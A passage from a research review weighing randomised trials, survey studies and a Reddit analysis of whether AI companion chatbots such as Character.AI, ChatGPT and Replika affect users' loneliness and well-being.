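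People who got a warm chatbot became more attached to it. They were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in AI companionship in the future. But they grew less fond of it over time. Warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People became most attached to moderately warm chatbots, and the warmest version put some people off.

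After the month, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The half-point gap in the August study is about 0.36 standard deviations. If a month with a warm chatbot harmed the average adult by close to that much, the effect would have shown up in this trial.

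The topic of conversation mattered slightly. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group was somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may not have harmed people directly, but that people may have missed a benefit they would have got from other conversations. The comparison with people who talked to the chatbot only once is less reliable than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials.

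Chatbot use can harm a few people even if its average effect is zero. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more but liking it less over the month, a pattern they associate with dependence. They estimated that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics.

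The trial is weaker evidence about Character.AI's heaviest users. Its participants spent at most three and a half hours with the chatbot over the month (own calculation), which some people on Character.AI exceed in two days, and most hadn't been looking for a companion. Everyone in the main trial talked to an AI, so the randomised comparison is between kinds of chatbot, not between using a chatbot and not using one.

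### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one of them, a randomised trial, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results, whichever condition they were in.

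The trial doesn't show whether heavy use causes harm, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use beyond what the study required. People who were already struggling may have talked more.

The same problem affects an apparent benefit of voice models. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that voice models were associated with better well-being in this trial after controlling for how long people used them. But the voice may have changed how long people talked, in which case controlling for time undoes some of the randomisation. The revised summary by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effect of voice.

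The other study used OpenAI's own records. The company showed some ChatGPT users an 11-question survey in a pop-up window and received 4,076 responses. It linked each response to the user's internal ID number so the researchers could compare the answers with that person's conversations. The researchers used automated classifiers to detect signs such as loneliness or affectionate language, and no human read the chats. They then calculated the share of each person's conversations that contained each sign, much as the Stanford researchers did with companionship.

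This has clear advantages over asking people to donate chats through a browser extension. Users didn't have to find and upload a file, they couldn't leave out embarrassing conversations, and the company got survey answers from about 17 times as many people as the 237 who donated chats in the Stanford study (own calculation).

But the records were incomplete. The linked analysis covered only conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI first offered only on phones, while the survey appeared only on the website. People also chose whether to answer the survey, so the respondents were still volunteers. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis without the cooperation of OpenAI, whose product is being studied. Donated chats let a university team study a company's product even if the company would rather it didn't.

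The survey also mainly asked how people saw ChatGPT, such as whether it was a tool or a friend, and did not include a full well-being scale. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, but the linked records can't show whether companionship use was associated with lower well-being. A much better test would combine OpenAI's method with the six statements from the Stanford survey, on a service like Character.AI.

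### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, at Aalto University in Finland, and colleagues elsewhere compared what people wrote on Reddit before and after they began discussing Replika, a companion app, there. They identified users who had written phrases like "my Replika" and collected their posts for a year before and a year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then matched 1,984 of them with similar users from three other groups: people who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants, and people who discussed neither. They matched users on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress they had expressed in the first year.

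They estimated the effect with difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. Suppose the share of posts that sound lonely rises from 1.0% to 1.8% among Replika users and from 0.5% to 0.7% in a comparison group. The estimated effect is the first group's rise of 0.8 percentage points minus the second group's rise of 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points.

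| Language in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with users of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All nine estimates are statistically significant. They are probably in percentage points, which would make 0.58 about six more lonely-sounding posts in every thousand.

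Yuan and colleagues present these as causal effects, but that is justified only if the groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. The method accounts for lasting differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament, but if someone joined a Replika forum shortly after a break-up, it can't separate the break-up's effect on their later posts from Replika's. The study also counts a person's first forum post as the date they started using Replika, when they may already have been using it for months.

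The outcome measure is another difficulty. The researchers measured language with programs trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and suicide. They collected people's entire Reddit histories, which apparently included posts in the Replika forums. A post there saying that a Replika helped someone through a lonely winter could raise the loneliness figure even though it describes an improvement. Repeating the analysis without posts about Replika would show how much this affects the results.

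### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also test cause and effect by taking chatbots away from people who already use them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group (p = .03) and met more people in person. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Broader well-being did not differ significantly at either point.

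This experiment does not test companionship, since 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. It does make displacement more believable, because using an AI for recipes and work seems to reduce people's contact with each other a little. A companion that someone talks to for three hours every evening might reduce it more, but people who have nobody to ask for everyday help have less contact to lose.

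The result is also somewhat fragile. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group received $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, versus 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for this.

### Feeling better after a chat

Several experiments have found that companions help, at least at first. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people were in a better mood after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

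A two-week experiment with first-semester students at a Canadian university had less encouraging results. The researchers assigned students to exchange daily messages with a supportive chatbot called Sam, to do the same with a random fellow student, or to keep a journal. The Association for Psychological Science reports that loneliness fell most among those who wrote to another student, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Metko notes in the newsletter *BrainPost* that the human pairs met in person at the beginning, which gave them an advantage.

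Companionship users could have lower well-being than other people even if chatbots give them short-term relief and never harm anyone. Suppose isolated people would average 4.0 on the well-being scale without chatbots, and talking to one raises this to 4.2. Everyone else averages 5.0 and doesn't use chatbots for companionship. In a survey, companionship users would average 0.8 points lower than other people, even though the chatbot had helped them, because their well-being was lower to begin with.

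Relief can also lead to harm later. A lonely woman might call a friend less often because opening the app is easier and works well enough, and after a year the friend may have stopped calling too. A survey at that point might show that she is worse off, even though an experiment that measured her mood after each chat would show a benefit.

The two effects could appear in the same survey. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that found both. In the Stanford well-being score, a gain in mood could partly hide a loss in relationships.

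Some uses may also help in the longer term. In another experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who practised a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to later have it with the real person. This would also count as companionship use in the Stanford questionnaire.

### Which explanation fits best

Of the three explanations, reverse causation has the strongest support and is the least surprising. Folk and Dunn found it with both of their measures. It probably accounts for a large part of the half-point gap, though nobody has measured how much among Character.AI users.

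The evidence that companionship use lowers well-being is weaker, but there is enough to take seriously. Three studies that followed people over time, on different platforms and with different measures, found at least some sign that heavier use preceded or accompanied a change for the worse. None can rule out confounding, and the estimates are small. The Character.AI follow-up comes closest to the original question. Its total estimate for companionship as a main use would explain about a third of the original gap if it were entirely causal, but some of it probably isn't.

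Given the randomised trials, rapid, large harm to the average adult is unlikely. The trials provide much less evidence about people who have spent two hours a night with the same chatbot for a year, and these are the users most people worry about. A trial that paid such users to stop for a month, as the deactivation study did with ChatGPT users, would be more informative than another survey. It would need safeguards, because some participants may have nobody else to talk to.

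On present evidence, sustained, heavy companionship use seems somewhat more likely than not to make some people a little less happy, probably in part by reducing the time they spend with others. It is much less likely to cause the whole gap in well-being, so quitting Character.AI would probably not make a typical companionship user half a point happier.
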